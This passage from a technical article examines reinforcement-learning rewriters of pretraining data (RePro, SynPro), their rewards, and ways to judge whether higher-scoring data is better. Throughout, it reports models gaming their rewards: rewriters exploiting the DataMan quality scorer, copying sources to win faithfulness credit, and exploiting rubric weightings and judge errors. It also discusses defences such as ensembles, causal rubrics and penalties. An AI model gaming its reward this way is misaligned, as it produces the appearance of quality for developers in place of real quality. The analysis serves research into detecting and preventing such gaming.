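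The balance between quality and faithfulness depends on the weight of the DataMan term. An extra DataMan point is worth as much as one faithfulness test at a weight of 1, all three tests combined at RePro's setting of 3, and twice that total at 6. Yu and Xiong found that every reward rose steadily at each of these weights. At the highest weight, the DataMan reward rose faster but the faithfulness rewards fluctuated more. They reported only reward curves for this comparison, not downstream results.

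The weight may matter little because a high rating and faithfulness rarely conflict. If a faithful rewrite and an unfaithful one both gain a DataMan point, the faithful one scores higher at any weight. The weight decides the outcome only when the unfaithful rewrite gets the higher rating.

### Which rewards does SynPro need?

SynPro's faithfulness test for rephrased pages is all or nothing, so keeping the right length doesn't make up for losing structure. But gaining one DataMan point can still make up for failing the whole test, as in RePro.

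Pages rewritten as questions and answers need a different test, because their format has to change. For these, Yu and Xiong fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether the questions and answers are faithful to the page. The fine-tuned model had a validation accuracy of 95%. It rated 34.8% of the untrained rewriter's texts as faithful, 55.0% after training without the faithfulness reward, and 96.1% after training with it.

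The last figure probably overstates SynPro's improvement, since the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result. A separate check compared named entities, such as people and places, with those in the source. Entity recall exceeded 80% for 76% of SynPro's texts and for 62% of the untrained model's. This supports the finding that SynPro improved, but suggests that it improved by less.

To compare the value of the rewards, Yu and Xiong use a recovery ratio, which is the share of the gap between repeating the source text and training on fresh text that a method closes:

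recovery ratio = (method − repetition) / (fresh text − repetition).

Each term is an average accuracy over nine tests. For the 400-million-parameter model, accuracy was 50.27% with SynPro, 46.75% with repetition and 51.21% with fresh text. SynPro's gain over repetition was therefore 3.52 points, or 79% of the 4.46-point gain from fresh text.

| Rewriters | Average accuracy | Recovery ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
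| All three rewards | 50.3% | 79% |
| No influence reward | 49.1% | 52% |
| No faithfulness reward | 48.5% | 39% |
| Untrained | 48.5% | 39% |
| No quality reward | 47.9% | 26% |

Training without the faithfulness reward brought no benefit over prompting, much as in RePro. Removing the DataMan quality reward hurt results most, making them worse than with no training. So DataMan was the most valuable part of the reward here, even though rewriters can game it. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

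### The price of faithfulness

A rewriter that stays close to its source can't add much knowledge. Yu and Xiong compared RePro with a question-and-answer prompt that involved no faithfulness reward. The prompt led to a lower overall average than the four-billion-parameter RePro rewriter but higher scores on world knowledge (23.0 against 21.2) and reading comprehension (11.2 against 7.2). Yu and Xiong think much of the prompt's gain came from facts already stored in the 30-billion-parameter model that wrote the questions and answers.

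A faithful rewrite also repeats the source's mistakes, such as the wrong year for a battle. Small additions can get through too, because one invented clause hardly changes the BERTScore of a long page. RePro, for example, added a mention of "initial advances" at Gallipoli.

Models can also game a faithfulness reward by copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved passages and are rewarded for the share of their sentences that the passages support. A copied sentence is always supported, so the models learned to copy instead of writing their own sentences. Penalising copying or KL divergence only led them to other shortcuts.

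The paper's solution gives credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself. Two language models rated the resulting answers above those from all the other training methods, but only about as good as the original model's. The solution therefore kept training from making the answers worse, but didn't improve them overall.

RePro discourages copying in a different way, by using DataMan to reward quality, which a copy doesn't improve. Yu and Xiong expected a rewriter without this reward to simply copy, so they didn't test one. The meaning test also has a threshold, so a rewrite with a BERTScore of 0.7 earns as much on that test as an exact copy.

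### Rewarding the effect on training

Data influence addresses the problem more directly, by rewarding a text's estimated effect on a model instead of its apparent quality. The influence of a rewrite x is the amount by which training on it lowers the loss on a reference set:

L(reference, model) − L(reference, model trained on x).

SynPro avoids a separate training step for every rewrite by swapping the two texts:

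influence(x) = L(x, model) − L(x, model trained on reference).

Each rewrite then needs only two loss measurements.

The swap works because of how gradients behave. A gradient is the direction in which changing a model's parameters raises its loss fastest, and training moves the model the opposite way. Let g(x) be the gradient for the rewrite, g(ref) the gradient for the reference set, and η the size of a training step. A small step on either text lowers the loss on the other by about

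η × g(x) · g(ref).

The dot product is the same in either order, so both versions give about the same answer.

Influence failed as a reward in RePro but helped in SynPro. When Yu and Xiong replaced RePro's DataMan reward with influence, the reward stayed low and then dropped to zero as the rewriter stopped rephrasing. In SynPro, adding influence to the other rewards raised the recovery ratio from 52% to 79%. Both experiments used FLAN as the reference set but differed in several other ways.

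| | RePro experiment | SynPro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate | Effect of training on the rewrite | Swapped version, with training on FLAN |
| Model being helped | 400 million parameters, 10,000 steps into training | A model that has stopped improving |
| Rewriter at the start | Untrained Qwen3-4B | OLMo2-1B-Instruct, already trained on quality and faithfulness |
| Role of influence | Replaces the DataMan reward | Added to DataMan and faithfulness rewards |

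Yu and Xiong suggest that the signal was too fine-grained for RePro's rewriter to learn from. The other differences may matter too, but no experiment has tested them separately. In SynPro, DataMan and the faithfulness test still provide a signal when influence is mostly noise, and a rewriter that produced nothing would lose both rewards.

The model's earlier training on the source pages may also help prevent gaming. By the time SynPro uses influence, the model has trained on these pages many times and has little left to learn from the originals. The average influence was 0.01 for source pages and 0.28 for versions rephrased by the untrained rewriter, so rephrasing a page scores much higher than leaving it unchanged. RePro's 400-million-parameter model was less than halfway through training and had probably never trained on most of the pages used to train the rewriter, so the original pages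 may have been about as useful to it as rewrites.

Influence can probably also be gamed. SynPro's influence score is high when training on FLAN makes a text easier to predict, and FLAN consists of instructions with answers, so a rewriter could raise its reward by imitating that format. Yu and Xiong found that training the rewriter more than doubled the average influence of question-and-answer texts, from 0.12 to 0.29, but raised the average for rephrased pages only from 0.28 to 0.32. They attribute the larger gain to presenting familiar content in new forms, which is also plausible.

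Influence doesn't measure faithfulness either. Its correlation with the meaning score was −0.09 on the documents checked, so it needs a separate faithfulness reward. Fan and colleagues likewise combine influence with checks on format, triviality and safety. A more exact estimate of influence wouldn't remove this need. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* computes influence through the whole training process, but the quality of the result still depends on the measurement it targets.

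An advantage of using influence as the reward is that a trick may stop working. When SynPro's rewriters stayed fixed, the share of texts with positive influence fell quickly because the model memorised their output. Updating the rewriters kept the share higher. A stock phrase that gets a high reward at first should get less once the model has learned to predict it, whereas DataMan would give it the same rating every time.

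### Rubrics

Another defence is to use a scorer that is harder to game, such as one that rates many criteria. Yu and Xiong trained RePro only on DataMan's overall rating, yet its rewrites also improved on the other 13 criteria, which suggests that the rewriter didn't raise one rating at the expense of the rest. Top ratings for creativity and knowledge novelty remained rare, as one would expect from a faithful rewriter. However, the same small model produces all the ratings, so they may share the same errors.

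A reward that adds up many criteria can also be gamed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a response can fail a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric gives three points for correct facts and one each for headings, examples, a friendly tone and a summary. A page with false claims can get four points by meeting the other criteria, one more than a correct page that meets none of them. One remedy is to group criteria and award points only if a text meets all of the criteria in the group, as SynPro's test for rephrased pages does.

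The judge that applies the rubric can also make mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) deleted content from responses and found that judges sometimes still awarded points for it. Removing one undeserved award could change a response's GRPO advantage from positive to negative, so such a mistake can reinforce a response that training should discourage.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the familiar pattern when a model is trained on a rubric: quality on tasks outside the training distribution rises and then falls. To counter this, it leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any one of them. This needs no extra calls to the judge, but it won't help if every criterion rewards an academic tone. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial answers to find defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

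### Removing a known bias

If developers know which irrelevant feature a classifier rewards, they can sometimes remove it from the training examples. Nait Saada and colleagues eliminated their OpenOrca classifier's bias toward short documents by matching the lengths of the web examples to OpenOrca's. Changing the lengths of only the trusted documents had left the bias in place.

Matching the positive and negative examples by length keeps the classifier from using length to tell them apart. If 200-word documents are equally common in both sets, the likelihood ratio for that length is 1, so it favors neither class. Adding enough academic-sounding web pages to the negative examples could in principle remove a preference for an academic tone in the same way. But developers would have to know about the bias first, and a rewriter might then find another one.

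*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, which trains reward models without requiring a list of irrelevant features. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. If it inserts a factual error into a good answer, for example, the reward model learns to prefer the original.

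Other examples teach the reward model what to ignore. Crome takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so the reward model shouldn't prefer the longer or better formatted one. With d for the difference between the two scores and σ for the logistic function, which turns d into a probability, the loss for a tie is

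−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A difference of 2 raises it to 1.13.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs reached 87.8% accuracy when trained with Crome, 81.2% with ordinary training, and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust. They also tested 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing and irrelevant code. Crome beat RRM on 21 of them, but its accuracy was still about a fifth lower than on the unchanged answers.

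The Crome paper tested Crome under pressure by using it to choose the best of several drafts, and GPT-4 compared its choices with RRM's. With 4 drafts, Crome's choice won 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one, so Crome's relative advantage did not clearly grow with pressure. Choosing from 32 drafts also adds at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence, and the paper did not test Crome in reinforcement learning.

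They suggest synthetic training data as a future use, but a data scorer would need different tie examples because it reads a text without a question. One could label a page and its Wikipedia-style paraphrase as a tie. Srivastava and colleagues found that paraphrased ties helped in their setting, although a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. It's also unclear that the two versions should tie as training data, because Niklaus and colleagues trained better models on Wikipedia-style paraphrases than on the pages themselves.

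### Using several scorers

An ensemble combines several scorers in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced this defence for models trained on human feedback. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways the earlier paper combines scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the scorers.

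Suppose three scorers give one rewrite 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 2. Both rewrites average 4. Using the lowest score instead gives 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives 4 and 3, since the variances are 0 and 2. Both methods favour the rewrite on which the scorers agree.

According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments found that such cautious combinations can greatly reduce over-optimisation, especially when the training labels are noisy. But they can't correct mistakes that all the scorers share. If each scorer's error has variance v and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average of m scorers has an error variance of

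v × (c + (1 − c)/m).

With a correlation of 0.8, four scorers reduce the variance by only 15%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 20%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward model ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

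Data scorers share errors too. Wikipedia style raised the scores from all three scorers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested, so using the lowest of the three scores as the reward could still favor that style. How to combine scores also depends on the purpose. Su and colleagues used the highest of three ratings to find more good web pages. If the highest rating were used as a reward, a rewriter could succeed by exploiting errors in any one scorer.

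### Updating the scorer during training

A fixed scorer can't adjust to tricks the rewriter learns during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fixed rubrics become outdated as a model changes. *MetaRubric* uses the model's responses to adapt the rubric.

The clearest evidence for updating penalties during training comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, which adds such penalties to a reward model's score. On counselling and creative writing, models trained this way usually got lower scores from the reward model than models trained on its score alone. But their final benchmark results were better than the best results that training on the score alone reached at any point, so stopping that training at the best moment would not have matched them.

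Developers could update a classifier like fastText by adding the rewriter's output to the negative examples. If the output is full of academic phrases, those phrases become more common among the negatives and earn lower scores. But the classifier might learn to recognise the rewriter's output and give all of it low scores, including the good rewrites. Adding only bad rewrites would avoid this, but developers would first have to identify them without relying on the scorer. There seems to be no published test of this approach on a rewriter of training data.

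### Limiting the pressure

Developers can also limit how far a rewriter moves from its starting point. RePro and SynPro use a KL penalty of 0.005 per nat, which is too weak to stop a rewriter from gaining DataMan points. In RePro, the penalty would have to be 0.3 per nat, sixty times as large, for ten nats of divergence to cancel the reward from one DataMan point.

A penalty that large would also discourage useful changes, since KL divergence rises whether the rewriter learns to remove menus or facts. In their chatbot experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

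Early stopping requires a way to tell when quality has peaked, and the reward score can't provide it. RePro's rewriter trained for 2,000 steps and SynPro's for 600. Yu and Xiong report no downstream results from earlier checkpoints of either rewriter, so a shorter or longer run might have given better data.

A measure that is not part of the reward can reveal problems that the reward misses. When RePro's rewriter was trained without faithfulness rewards, measures of faithfulness fell, but the DataMan score did not reflect the problem. Once such a measure is added to the reward, the rewriter can learn to game it too, so it is no longer an independent check. Yu and Xiong therefore also measured how similar SynPro's rephrased pages were to their sources using an embedding model that was not part of the reward. The trained rewriter's pages were closer to their sources on that measure too, with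 an average similarity of 0.94.

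## How can one tell whether higher-scoring data is better data?

The most direct check is to train a model on the data and test it, but even DCLM's smallest standard run takes 26 hours on an H100. So researchers usually begin with faster checks, such as using a second scorer or comparing each rewrite with its source. These can expose bad data, but they can't show that a dataset will produce a better model.

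### A second scorer

RePro's rewrites also scored well on DCLM's fastText classifier, which was not part of the reward. The cutoff for the top tenth of rewrites was above 0.2 for RePro and about 0.03 for the best of the other rewriting methods. Yu and Xiong conclude that such gains "cannot be artifacts of overfitting to the DataMan reward signal".

The rise in fastText scores suggests that the rewriter wasn't only exploiting mistakes unique to DataMan. A phrase that DataMan overrates and fastText doesn't would not be expected to raise the fastText score. But two scorers can share a mistake. Suppose their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. If a rewriter gains one point purely from the first scorer's error, the second score will rise by about half a point on average, although the text is no better.

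DataMan and fastText may well both give higher scores to formal, tidy prose. DataMan's criteria include professionalism, style consistency and structural standardisation, and the rewriter trained with fastText came to write in an academic tone. RePro also used fastText to select the rewrites for its training set, so fastText can't serve as an independent check on the finished data.

Yu and Xiong also report that 63.5% of RePro's top-scoring rewrites came from source pages below the fastText cutoff, which they take to mean that rewriting turned low-quality data into high-quality data. This share would be zero if rewriting kept every page's rank, and about 90% if it shuffled the ranks completely, because nine tenths of the source pages are below the cutoff. The share therefore measures how much the ranking changed, not whether the pages improved. The table compares this share with the downstream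 performance of 400-million-parameter models.

| Rewriting method | Top-scoring rewrites from low-scoring pages | Average of 22 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained rewriter, prompted | 31.0% | 19.8 |
| ProX | 39.0% | 19.6 |
| WRAP | 42.5% | 19.5 |
| RePro | 63.5% | 21.7 |

RePro is highest in both columns, but among the other three methods, a larger share goes with slightly worse performance. The differences between those three are too small to be evidence of a real trade-off, but a developer couldn't have used the share to choose among them.

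### What changed in the text?

Reading a few rewrites can show where a higher score came from. RePro's rewrite of the interview question about shifting 0xFF two places to the right raised the page's fastText score from the 4.8th percentile to the 97.9th. Both versions give the correct answer, 0x3F, with the same reasoning.

The main changes were the labels for the question and the answer, and a confident explanation in place of the candidate's "i THINK". The new wording resembles the questions and answers in the classifier's trusted set, so the format may account for much of the rise in score.

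A developer could find out by making the changes one at a time and scoring each version. The last version should replace 0x3F with 0x7F, the result of shifting only one place. FastText relies on words and pairs of neighbouring words, so this error would probably change the score very little, even though the page would contain a wrong answer. The test would take a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

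In another example, the source is a philosophy abstract followed by about a dozen catalogue links, such as "Export citation" and "Mark as duplicate". RePro removed the links and lightly paraphrased the abstract, which moved the page from the 35.8th percentile to the 95.7th. This rise is easier to justify, since learning to predict catalogue links does little to improve a language model. But cleaning alone seems to help only modestly. ProX, which edits pages mainly by deleting and normalising text, raised the 400-million-parameter model's average by 0.6 points, while RePro raised it by 2.8.

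Yu and Xiong also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite classify the changes in 100 of RePro's rewrites. The most common change was paraphrasing, followed by removing irrelevant content. Most changes therefore concern presentation, and only training a model on the rewrites can show how much that helps.

### Is the content still there?

RePro's rewrites supported 95% of their sources' main points. This measure, called key-point recall, can detect missing content but not added claims, as the page about Gallipoli shows.

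If that page's five listed facts are the key points, the rewrite from the fastText-trained model supports only two, the location and the withdrawal commemorated on ANZAC Day. Its recall is therefore 40%, which correctly indicates a poor rewrite. But the long essay from the rewriter trained without faithfulness rewards supports all five, so its recall is 100% despite a wrong starting date and several added claims. These additions would lower its precision, the share of a rewrite's claims that the source supports.

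Named-entity recall is simpler, since it only checks whether the source's people, places and other names appear in the rewrite. A rewrite could wrongly say that Turkey attacked Britain and still get a perfect score, because both names are present. Changing "deaths" to "casualties" wouldn't change the score either.

Embedding similarity compares the overall content of two texts, so it can detect a change of subject that leaves the names in place. It is poor at detecting a wrong digit or a missing "not", because either one barely changes a long page's embedding. SynPro's average of 0.94 is hard to interpret without knowing what two different pages on the same subject would score.

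An exact copy of a page would score perfectly on all these measures, so they can show that a rewriter preserved the page but not that it improved it.

### Can measures of a whole dataset predict its value?

A dataset can consist of excellent texts that all teach the same thing, which no check on single texts can detect. One way to measure variety is the Vendi score. It starts from a table of similarities between n texts, in which 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. After dividing the table by n, one computes its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and the score is

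exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The result is an effective number of different texts. Four identical texts give 1, four completely different ones give 4, and two pairs of identical texts give 2. G-Vendi applies the same formula to gradients, so two texts count as similar if training on them would change a model in similar ways. Two differently worded explanations of photosynthesis might get a high diversity score from a measure based on words but have nearly the same effect on the model.

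The Hugging Face study by Niklaus and colleagues is useful for testing such predictors because it trained models on data from many prompts and rewriters. According to an online companion to the study, Hugging Face scored every rewrite with both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM scorers and recorded the change from the source. Backlist, a link aggregator, reports that most diversity measures failed to predict data quality across 83 experiments, while G-Vendi stood out. That is promising for comparing finished datasets, but G-Vendi might not work as a reward, because random strings of characters could also produce very different gradients.

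The study's results for unmodified web pages show how far a quality score can be trusted. The table shows the average over all 12 tests and the results on ARC's science questions and HellaSwag's everyday scenes.

| Training data | Average | ARC | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb pages rated 0 or 1 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| DCLM | 13.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |

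Within FineWeb, training on pages with higher educational scores gives a better benchmark average and far better results on ARC, but worse results on HellaSwag. DCLM's pages, selected by a different scorer, gave a better average than FineWeb's highest-rated pages. A developer who used the FineWeb-Edu score to compare the two collections could easily choose the one that gives the lower average.

A source page's score can also be a poor predictor of its rewrite's value. When Niklaus and colleagues had a small model turn pages into FAQ lists, the rewrites of pages rated 0 or 1 gave an average of 14.39, and those of pages rated 4 or 5 gave 14.45. The source page's score mattered more for tutorials, where the averages were 12.99 and 14.30.

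They also counted the different openings in 10,000 word problems from each of six small models and checked the arithmetic. The last column shows the average downstream result when each model rewrote pages in four formats, including word problems.

| Rewriter | Distinct openings | Correct equations | Downstream average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 57.3% | 16.6 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 71.1% | 15.5 |
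| Granite 3 | 1,627 | 61.8% | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 71.6% | 14.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 68.1% | 14.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 78.9% | 14.5 |

The top and bottom rows fit the study's conclusion that variety matters more than consistent formatting, but the middle of the table doesn't. Falcon came second with few different openings, while Gemma came fifth with almost as many as SmolLM2. The rank correlation with downstream performance is 0.49 for openings and −0.71 for correct equations. With only six models, neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a correlation above about 0.89 in either direction.

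Niklaus and colleagues point out that SmolLM2's own training included rewriting tasks, which may be another cause of its success. Some of the variety in its output may also have come from not following the prompt. Almost a quarter of the texts it produced when asked for word problems contained no digits, and one published example is just a question about who the architect Paul Revere Williams was.

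Predicting performance may be easier for data with a narrow purpose. *SynQuE* (2025) compares several measures that take little compute on synthetic data for sentiment analysis, database queries, web navigation and image classification. One of them, LENS, has a language model describe how the synthetic data differs from real data and use the description as a rubric. The measures correlated moderately to strongly with performance on real test data. Pretraining data is harder to judge this way because it has no single task to match.

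### Training models on the data

In a fair comparison, every model trains on the same number of tokens, because longer training usually produces a better model. The number of distinct tokens also matters. Yu and Xiong trained on 28.8 billion tokens each time and varied the number of distinct tokens from 14.4 billion to 28.8 billion. RePro beat WRAP, ProX and unmodified pages at every number of distinct tokens tested, so its advantage doesn't depend on one level of repetition. RePro did worst with 28.8 billion distinct tokens, where no text was repeated but the training set included lower-scoring text.

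Small differences can also arise by chance. The results of Yu and Xiong's repeated baseline runs varied by far less than RePro's gain, but those runs don't include the random variation from training a rewriter and generating the text.

Another of their experiments suggests that generation adds more variation. They prompted the untrained rewriter at three settings that control how randomly it chooses words, and the averages were 19.7, 19.8 and 20.0. Scores in single categories varied much more, with commonsense reasoning ranging from 24.3 to 27.0. RePro scored 28.5 in that category, so its lead over prompting there ranges from 1.5 to 4.1 points, depending on the setting.

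Niklaus and colleagues measured the effect of chance more thoroughly. They trained models of four sizes on either highly rated FineWeb pages alone or an equal mix of those pages and rewrites in table form. For each size and dataset, they combined each of three random starting points for the model with each of three random orders of the data, for 72 runs in all. The table gives means and standard deviations.

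| Model size | Web pages | Web pages and tables | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 9.59 ± 0.44 | 14.30 ± 0.20 | 4.71 |
| 1.7B | 12.09 ± 0.27 | 17.25 ± 0.16 | 5.16 |
| 2.9B | 12.67 ± 0.22 | 17.89 ± 0.19 | 5.22 |
| 6.2B | 13.38 ± 0.49 | 18.61 ± 0.20 | 5.23 |

The gain is always more than ten times the larger of the two standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. The same figures cast doubt on some of the study's smaller differences, which come from single runs. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the 0.15 gap between FAQ lists and tutorials could easily be noise. Word problems from a one-billion-parameter rewriter beat those from a 27-billion-parameter one by 0.55, or about two standard deviations. This is reasonable evidence that the larger model doesn't help, but weaker evidence that it does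 harm.

A compute-matched control tests whether the compute spent on rewriting would have been better spent on longer training. RePro beat such a control, a model trained on the source pages for four times as many tokens. But the control scored 25.8 on world knowledge, while the ordinary baseline scored 28.7 after a shorter run on better pages, so the choice of pages probably weakened the control.

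The control is strict about compute, though, because it counts all the rewriting against a single model. The totals match only if rewriting took about three times as much compute as pretraining the 1.4-billion-parameter model. If a developer used the same rewrites to train ten such models, rewriting would add only about 30% to the training compute.

### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

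Adding WRAP's rewrites raised the average by 0.5 points at 400 million parameters, but lowered it by 0.2 at 1.4 billion and by 1.4 at 2.8 billion. A developer who tested only the smallest size would have adopted a method that lowers the average for larger models. Yu and Xiong suggest that WRAP's limited diversity and weaker preservation of the original text matter more as models grow.

The tables in the 72-run experiment did much better, with almost the same gain at every size from 1.7 billion to 6.2 billion parameters. But all the models trained on 21 billion tokens. That is about 42 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and only about 3.4 for the largest, far fewer than developers normally use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gain holds for larger models, but not that it holds with much longer training.

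Testing several model sizes and training lengths is more informative than repeating one small run many times, because a trend across scales can show that a gain is shrinking or about to reverse. Repeating a run only makes the result more precise at that scale. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best strictness for a filter can change with compute, so a correct ranking of datasets at one scale may not hold at another.

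### Benchmarks are proxies too

Downstream tests can also mislead, because test questions leak onto the web and a quality filter may keep them more often than other text. *Gaperon*, an October 2025 report on French-English language models, found that the DCLM classifier ranked all samples from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%.

Suppose a crawl has a million documents, ten of which contain leaked test questions. A filter that keeps the top 5% leaves 50,000 documents, including all ten leaks. The leaks have gone from 10 per million documents to 200 per million, a twentyfold increase. In general, a filter that keeps a share k of all documents and a share p of the leaked ones multiplies their concentration by

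p / k.

DCLM's usual cutoff keeps the top 10% of the data, so filtering could make leaked test questions at most ten times as common. The increase would be smaller if the filter removed some of them, which is likely when a question appears on a long page of other text. A model trained on the filtered data could do better on MMLU partly because it had seen more of the questions.

Niklaus and colleagues looked for leaks by searching for documents that share ten consecutive words with a test item. The table gives the number of matching documents per billion tokens. The MMLU figures are calculated from each test's share of the matches.

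| Training data | All tests | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb pages rated 0 or 1 | 814 | 285 |
| FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5 | 841 | 286 |
| DCLM | 365 | 66 |
| ReWire | about 1,900 | about 230 |

The FineWeb-Edu scorer doesn't seem to concentrate leaks, since its highest-rated and lowest-rated pages have almost the same number of matches. DCLM has fewer matches than either group, so leaks are unlikely to explain why it gave better results than FineWeb. The DCLM filter could still have increased the concentration of leaks from an even lower level. Testing that would require running the same search on RefinedWeb, the collection before filtering.

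More matches also didn't reliably mean better scores. About three quarters of ReWire's matches were with HellaSwag and PIQA, yet the model trained on ReWire scored slightly lower on both tests than the model trained on DCLM. Some matches may be harmless, because ten shared words can come from a common source and needn't include the answer. The search can also miss leaks, especially in rewritten data. Rewriting highly rated FineWeb pages in four formats lowered the number of matches from 841 to an average of 735, but a reworded test question can still reveal the answer.

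*Gaperon* also measures the effect of deliberate contamination by training its models further on data that includes benchmark test sets. The models reached competitive benchmark results, even on some tests left out of the training data, while the quality of their writing declined moderately. When test sets made up 75% of the mix, the models were still only somewhat ahead of comparable open models. A much smaller number of accidental leaks may therefore have less effect than the twentyfold figure suggests.

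The same project shows that benchmarks can rank models differently from other measures of usefulness. Its researchers trained a scorer to favour accurate, clear and grammatical pages instead of educational ones. Models trained mainly on the data it selected did worse on benchmarks than most models of similar size, but tended to beat them in both French and English when a language model judged their continuations of ordinary texts.

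The judge is a second scorer, so its preference has the same weakness as the fastText check on RePro. The project's filter was trained on a language model's ratings of clarity, coherence and grammar, and a language model acting as judge probably favors much the same qualities. Human readers who didn't know which model wrote each text would provide a more independent check. Developers can also use benchmark questions written after the crawl, which can't have leaked into it. Comparing models' losses across datasets, as in data-conditioning, requires no test questions, but filtered data can raise a model's loss while improving its answers.
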